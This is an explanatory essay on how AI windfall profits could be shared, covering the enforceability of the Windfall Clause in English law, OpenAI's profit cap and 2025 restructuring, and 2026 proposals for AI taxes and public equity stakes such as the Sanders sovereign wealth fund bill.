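One reply to Leike was that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a firm has hired the best lawyers, another billion dollars does little to change the evidence or the judge's mind. This argument is more convincing for litigation than for finding loopholes, since a firm needs only one loophole. The distributor could also spend heavily once there was a windfall to fight over. The American states that sued the tobacco companies paid their lawyers more than $8 billion, largely in fees that depended on winning, and a claim to $488 billion would attract lawyers on similar terms. Those lawyers would still have to work with the contract as originally drafted.

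O'Keefe responded by proposing terms from loan agreements, in which borrowers routinely accept rules about their accounts and where they are based. The firm would also pay the distributor's legal fees. O'Keefe thought it best to turn the claim into a security that investors could buy and sell. Those investors would have their own reasons to enforce it, though the distributor would have sold them part of the windfall.

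These safeguards assume that courts can still make the firm obey. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that a firm that owed such large sums would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. Among other measures, they suggested giving distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation.

### What an English court could do about a breach

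*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's analysis of the Windfall Clause, identifies the lack of good remedies as the Clause's most serious weakness in English law. If the windfall has already arrived, the distributor can sue for a known sum. Compensation is harder to get if the firm breaks the contract earlier, for instance by selling its AI. English courts set damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word, but only for losses that both sides knew were "not unlikely" to follow from a breach. The court adjusts the award for the chance that the loss would have happened, and awards nothing if that chance is only speculative. The distributor would have to persuade a judge that the firm had been on its way to earning more than 1% of world output, using technical evidence that the firm holds.

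The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order that makes the firm do what it promised. English courts usually grant this only if money would be an inadequate substitute, which is hard to argue when the promise was to pay money. They refuse it if the distributor gave nothing in return for the pledge, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. Selling the firm's AI to an unsuspecting buyer would therefore both break the pledge and prevent the distributor from getting the order.

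Better drafting would make the pledge somewhat easier to enforce. The contract could send disputes about damages to a panel of experts, though the firm would press for experts who doubt that a windfall is coming. The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, but an English court might strike that out as a penalty. In Delaware, the statement would weaken the directors' defence that the pledge cost almost nothing. A pledge payable in shares might be easier to enforce, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a firm to hand them over.

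The pledge could be void under competition law if many firms signed and publicly encouraged one another to join, because the British regulator might treat it as a coordinated restriction of competition. The law student considers this unlikely, but still advises signatories not to publicise the pledge. If they followed that advice, they would lose much of the goodwill that was meant to be a reason for signing.

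### When breaking the contract pays

Suppose a signatory owes $488 billion and expects a default to cost it $10 billion in legal fees and lost goodwill. Let p be the chance that a court eventually makes it pay in full.

Cost of paying: $488 billion

Expected cost of defaulting: p × $488 billion + $10 billion

The firm gains by defaulting unless p is above 1 − 10/488, or about 98%. If a default cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the threshold would be about 80%. A tax authority can make nonpayment less profitable by fining evaders, but English and American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach.

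A pledge that courts would probably enforce could still raise most of the money, though the uncertainty makes it worth less than its face value. If both sides think a court is 80% likely to enforce it, the firm expects to lose about $400 billion by fighting, and the distributor expects to win about $390 billion, less its own costs. Both would do better to settle for around that much.

### OpenAI's profit cap

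The closest any AI firm has come to a Windfall Clause is the profit cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019 and abolished in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in March 2019 to raise capital. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Profits beyond what OpenAI owed its investors and staff would go to the nonprofit.

Later investors accepted lower multiples. A federal court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives Microsoft's terms. Microsoft could take up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. The 2023 cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025 and would have reached $372 billion after ten increases. OpenAI's testimony put the overall cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in profits only after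 that cap was reached.

The caps became an obstacle when OpenAI needed far more money. SoftBank made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the caps. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The foundation gets those additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

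The exchange leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the foundation gave up most of what it would have received from a windfall. A rough comparison assumes an overall cap of $250 billion and ignores taxes, timing and the warrant. If OpenAI pays out $300 billion over its lifetime, the foundation gets $78 billion from its shares, compared with $50 billion under the cap. Both arrangements give the foundation the same amount if the total is about $338 billion. If the total is $5 trillion, the foundation gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4.75 trillion.

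In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would honour the warrant and noted that it had not disclosed how many extra shares the foundation would get. Transformer reports that he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

The nonprofit was poorly placed to defend its claim because it also controlled the company that wanted to remove the cap. The two boards overlapped so much that Delaware gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. State attorneys general had to protect the public's interest. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*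 (2025). Kathy Jennings, the attorney general, spent a year on the review and hired an independent financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got OpenAI to drop its original plan to end the nonprofit's control.

Jennings secured conditions that let the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only its mission in safety decisions. None of her conditions restored the cap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the two states and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

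Elon Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, sued to enforce its original purpose. OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to do so, but in January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that in California a donor can enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general. In May, however, a jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. According to the Daily Journal, he had argued that the breach was complete only with Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the caps. The court's own account of that deal, however, includes the $60 billion cap.

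The jury decided only whether Musk sued in time, so nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke a promise. Musk has said he will appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). The January ruling does not bind other courts, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes donors' right to challenge such conversions as unsettled. A distributor could also miss the deadline to sue if it saw a signatory sell its AI and waited to find out whether a windfall followed.

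### What AI firms have pledged so far

No AI firm has publicly signed the Windfall Clause or a comparable promise to give away a share of its profits. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal wealth, and the company will match its staff's share donations, according to Fortune (2026). At Forbes's estimate of $3.7 billion each, the founders' pledge comes to about $21 billion. That amount would grow with the value of their shares, but the pledge gives no outside body a claim on Anthropic's profits. Anthropic itself has promised $10,000 grants to at least 400 organisations that host members of its Claude Corps programme, according to Fortune, but these are fixed sums rather than a share of profits.

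The OpenAI Foundation's shares could bring in more than the Clause would. If OpenAI made $5 trillion in a year and paid all of it out, the foundation would receive $1.3 trillion before tax from a 26% stake, compared with $488 billion under the Windfall Function. But its percentage stake would shrink if OpenAI issued new shares to others, and the foundation has no duty to share the money equally among the world's people.

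## Should AI profits be shared through taxes or public ownership instead?

O'Keefe and colleagues did not offer the Windfall Clause as a substitute for taxes. They thought that a tax passed by a democratic government would often be more legitimate than a private pledge, and that firms might be more likely to pay it, given the powers of a state. But in 2020 they did not expect any government to tax an AI windfall and share it with the whole world. They thought a firm might accept a pledge more readily because it gets credit for giving money away but not for paying taxes. A pledge could also be made before the windfall arrived, whereas a firm that already had the money could spend heavily on lobbying against a new tax.

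Money from a pledge can also go to people anywhere, while tax revenue mostly benefits the country that collects it, and the countries most likely to host a windfall firm are already rich.

A firm could end up owing both a tax and a payment under the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommended letting a well-designed global tax replace the Clause, but not a badly designed national tax. They doubted that this distinction could be written into a contract in advance, so they suggested letting a signatory ask an independent international body to decide.

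### How well a windfall tax fits AI

A windfall tax does the least harm when the gain is a surprise and the investment behind it has already been made. AI profits do not fit this description well. Investors in an AI firm are already paying for the chance of a windfall, and they need large gains on their successful investments to cover losses on the rest. Founders who got their shares for almost nothing do have a real windfall, but a tax on the firm hits them and the investors equally. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a high return may be compensation for risk rather than economic rent.

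How much a tax would discourage investment depends partly on how many innovators can compete. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that if many equally skilled innovators can enter, competition drives their expected profits beyond costs down to zero, even though a few winners make fortunes. If only a few can compete, they can expect to earn more than their costs, and a government can tax some of the excess without driving them out. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently if the government had promised in advance to take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is plausible for a founder who mainly invests time, but less so for investors who must put tens of billions of dollars into an AI firm before it makes a profit.

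AI firms also have much of their investment still to make, so a tax on the returns from existing data centres and models would affect what investors expect to earn from new ones. A cash-flow tax can avoid this problem in theory. It lets a firm deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest on its loans. At a rate of 30%, a $100 billion data centre cuts the firm's tax bill by $30 billion, and the government later takes 30% of what the data centre earns. The government is in effect a shareholder that paid for its 30%, so a project worth doing before tax is still worth doing. But a firm with no profits has no tax bill to cut, so the government would have to send it the $30 billion. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses equally in this way is difficult to implement.

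A windfall tax on AI model developers would also raise nothing today. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. A tax on these larger companies would raise money, but officials would have to separate their AI profits from their profits on advertising or online shopping. And if developers compete hard on price, much of the gain from AI will go to their customers, and a tax on corporate profits can't capture it.

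An AI firm can assign its models and patents to a foreign subsidiary, whereas an oil company can't move its oil field. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argued in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxing AI would slow it down or send it abroad. Firms can move profits on paper much more easily than data centres and staff, so a country that taxes AI could lose revenue even if the industry stays. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* contrasts wages, which are hard to move or hide, with income from capital, which is subject to a patchwork of taxes.

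Another objection is that high profit does not in itself harm others. A carbon tax gives polluters a reason to pollute less, but a profits tax gives firms no reason to be safer, because it charges a firm that cures a disease as much as an equally profitable firm that sells something dangerous. One possible reply is that AI windfalls would probably come with large public risks, so a profits tax would fall on risky firms roughly as a fuel tax falls on the drivers who wear out the roads. But compulsory insurance or a tax on the risky activity would be better targeted. The case for taxing AI profits therefore rests mainly on who gains from AI and who loses.

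### Who gains when machines replace workers

Korinek and Stiglitz examine this with a model in which machines do exactly the same work as people. Output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and competition sets the wage at what one more unit of labour adds, F_L. Capital earns F_K per unit, so the two incomes add up to total output:

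(H + M) × F_L + K × F_K = F

Adding a little more machine labour raises output by F_L, which the new machine earns. The changes in everyone else's income must therefore cancel out:

(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

The first term is the income that existing workers lose as the wage falls, and the second is the equal amount that capital owners gain.

For example, let output be the square root of capital times labour, which gives half of it to each. An economy with 100 units of capital and 100 workers then adds 44 machines:

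| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 120 |
| Income of the 100 workers | 50 | 41.7 |
| Income of the owners of capital | 50 | 60 |
| Income of the owners of machines | 0 | 18.3 |

The owners of capital gain 10 without doing anything. The government could tax 8.3 of this and give it to the workers, who would then be as well off as before, while the owners of capital would still be ahead by 1.7. The owners of machines would pay nothing, so they would have the same reason to build them. In this model, the easiest gain to tax goes to people who own things that AI makes more valuable, and a tax on AI developers would not reach it.

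Taxing new capital discourages people from building it, so the government would have to tell old capital from new, which Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge is difficult. In the long run, people can build more capital, which supports wages, but they can't make more land. If land or another natural resource limits growth, its owners eventually collect the gains while real wages fall. Since taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, a land tax could compensate workers with little harm to the economy.

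Redistribution can leave everyone better off if it costs less than the innovation adds. If taxes and transfers waste too much, some workers will end up worse off no matter what the government does, and Korinek and Stiglitz think those workers are rational to oppose the technology. When markets work badly, innovation can even make both sides poorer. Their example is improved farming before the Great Depression. Crop prices collapsed, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city workers made.

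Korinek and Stiglitz also see compensation as a substitute for missing insurance. People who did not know whether they would become workers or innovators would have wanted to insure against losing their wages to machines, but nobody sold such a policy.

### What to tax as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. As AI reduces labour's share of income, they would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which the article discloses.

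A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. With a sales tax of 25%, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or earn 5% interest and buy $84 worth next year, which is still 5% more. A 50% tax on the interest would cut that gain to 2.5%. The sales tax also reduces what existing fortunes can buy, so it reaches AI shareholders when they spend their gains. However, poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the government would have to offset the burden on them with transfers or progressive rates.

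Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services that people buy for themselves, for instance with a charge per token, the unit of text that a model processes. They would exempt business use, and for now they oppose taxes on robots or computing hardware because these would discourage investment. But they support taxing economic rents from monopoly, and mention windfall profits taxes as one way to do it. In their working paper, they extend this to any computing hardware producers that earn such rents.

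A consumption tax would fail if AI companies reinvested almost everything and their owners spent little. For that case, the working paper models AI capital as a growing forest, where harvesting more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. In another version, where capital grows fast and people are less willing to shift consumption between years, the best tax is about 11%.

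### Taking shares instead of cash

Korinek and Lockwood also recommend public shareholdings, because these pay more if AI succeeds, just when tax revenue from wages would be falling. The effect on investment depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys them at the market price, it pays for the expected profits like any other investor, but if it takes them without paying, it is taxing the owners.

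Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American Equity Fund in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and the fund would also collect a tax on land. It would pay every citizen over 18. The land tax fits Korinek and Stiglitz's argument well, but the levy on companies does not single out rent, because a company that earns only a normal return of 5% on its value would give up half of that return.

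Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a larger share all at once. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over half of their equity within 90 days. Companies that also have other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public received a stake only in AI. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion, enough to pay each American more than $1,000 a year.

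The idea came from the law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*. Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to give the public half. Loss-making firms could pay this way without cash. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) points out a problem, which is that companies like OpenAI have no market price before they go public. The government would need a price to work out the fund's 5% payout, though not to take half of a company.

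For companies that already qualify, the tax would fall largely on past investment. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected one-off tax on existing capital is better in theory than repeatedly taxing its normal return, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear further seizures. Investors in newcomers would expect the tax from the start. In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of returning 1,200. If success means losing half the equity, investors can expect only 60 back and won't fund it.

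Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in the company's value. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

The bill might also face a challenge in court. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that if the American government acquired AI firms' shares, the courts might require it to compensate the owners. The LPE Project article argues that the bill imposes an ordinary tax, paid in shares, and cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Unlike oyster shells, however, the shares carry votes, which Sanders wants the commission to use to block company decisions.

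### The American debate in 2026

Ramzanali lists 34 options, including a windfall profits tax, public ownership, and taxes on data centres, chips, data, automation and wealth, and recommends no single approach. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur reviewed the proposals the same month in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Patel and Tracy Gordon had complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers were choosing a tax before deciding what it was for. ITEP, a tax research institute, distinguishes three aims: distributing income more fairly, charging for specific harms, and acquiring a public stake. A windfall tax serves the aim of fairer distribution but does little to charge for specific harms.

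Democrats have proposed several narrower taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the energy that data centres use, Representative Greg Casar wants a tax on tokens, and Senator Ron Wyden wants to limit tax breaks for new data centres and add an excise tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for stronger taxes to counter extreme inequality. Altman has reportedly offered 5% of OpenAI's equity to a national fund (AInauten News, *OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its equity*, 2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $43 billion.

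Opponents of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. The bill tries to prevent such moves by continuing to tax a company that relocates abroad if its management stays in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right think tank, argued more broadly to Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs had not come true and that Congress should stick to reforms that make sense with or without AI.

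Polcz and Bearer-Friend describe public co-ownership of AI as a bipartisan consensus, but it has not led to a law. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has often criticised AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad".

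### One firm under four schemes

The table is based on a hypothetical AI firm worth $5 trillion that makes $150 billion in profit in a year when gross world product is $120 trillion. It includes a windfall tax modelled on the European Union's 2022 energy levy, calculated as if the firm's profits had previously averaged $100 billion.

| Scheme | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | 1% × ($150 billion − $120 billion) | $0.3 billion a year |
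| EU-style windfall tax | 33% × ($150 billion − $120 billion) | $9.9 billion for the year |
| American Equity Fund | 2.5% × $5 trillion | $125 billion a year, in shares |
| Sanders bill | 50% × $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion once, in shares |

For comparison, the ordinary 21% federal corporate tax would take $31.5 billion. The firm might pay much less, though. Ramzanali cites effective rates ranging from 1.4% for Amazon to 7.9% for Alphabet.

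The $0.3 billion owed under the Clause comes to about four cents for each person on earth, but the Clause is meant for future windfalls, which this figure leaves out. If the firm's profits rose tenfold to $1.5 trillion, it would owe $70.8 billion under the Clause, or 236 times as much. The windfall tax depends on its baseline, so it would raise nothing if the firm had already been making $150 billion a year.

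The $125 billion estimate for the American Equity Fund doesn't account for the levy's effect on the share price. If the firm pays out all its profit, its $5 trillion value is its $150 billion profit divided by 3%, the gap between the return investors need and the growth they expect. Losing 2.5% of their stake every year would widen that gap to about 5.5%. Once investors expected the levy to last, they would value the shares at about $2.7 trillion, and the year's levy would be worth $68 billion. The firm would owe it even in a year without profits. The $125 billion estimate also excludes the land tax.

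The Sanders bill would yield $2.5 trillion if the whole firm counted as an AI business and its share price didn't fall. That sum is wealth rather than yearly income. The fund would have to pay out 5% of it, or $125 billion, each year, but half of the firm's profit is only $75 billion. Even if the firm paid out everything it earned, the fund would have to sell $50 billion of its shares each year to make up the difference.
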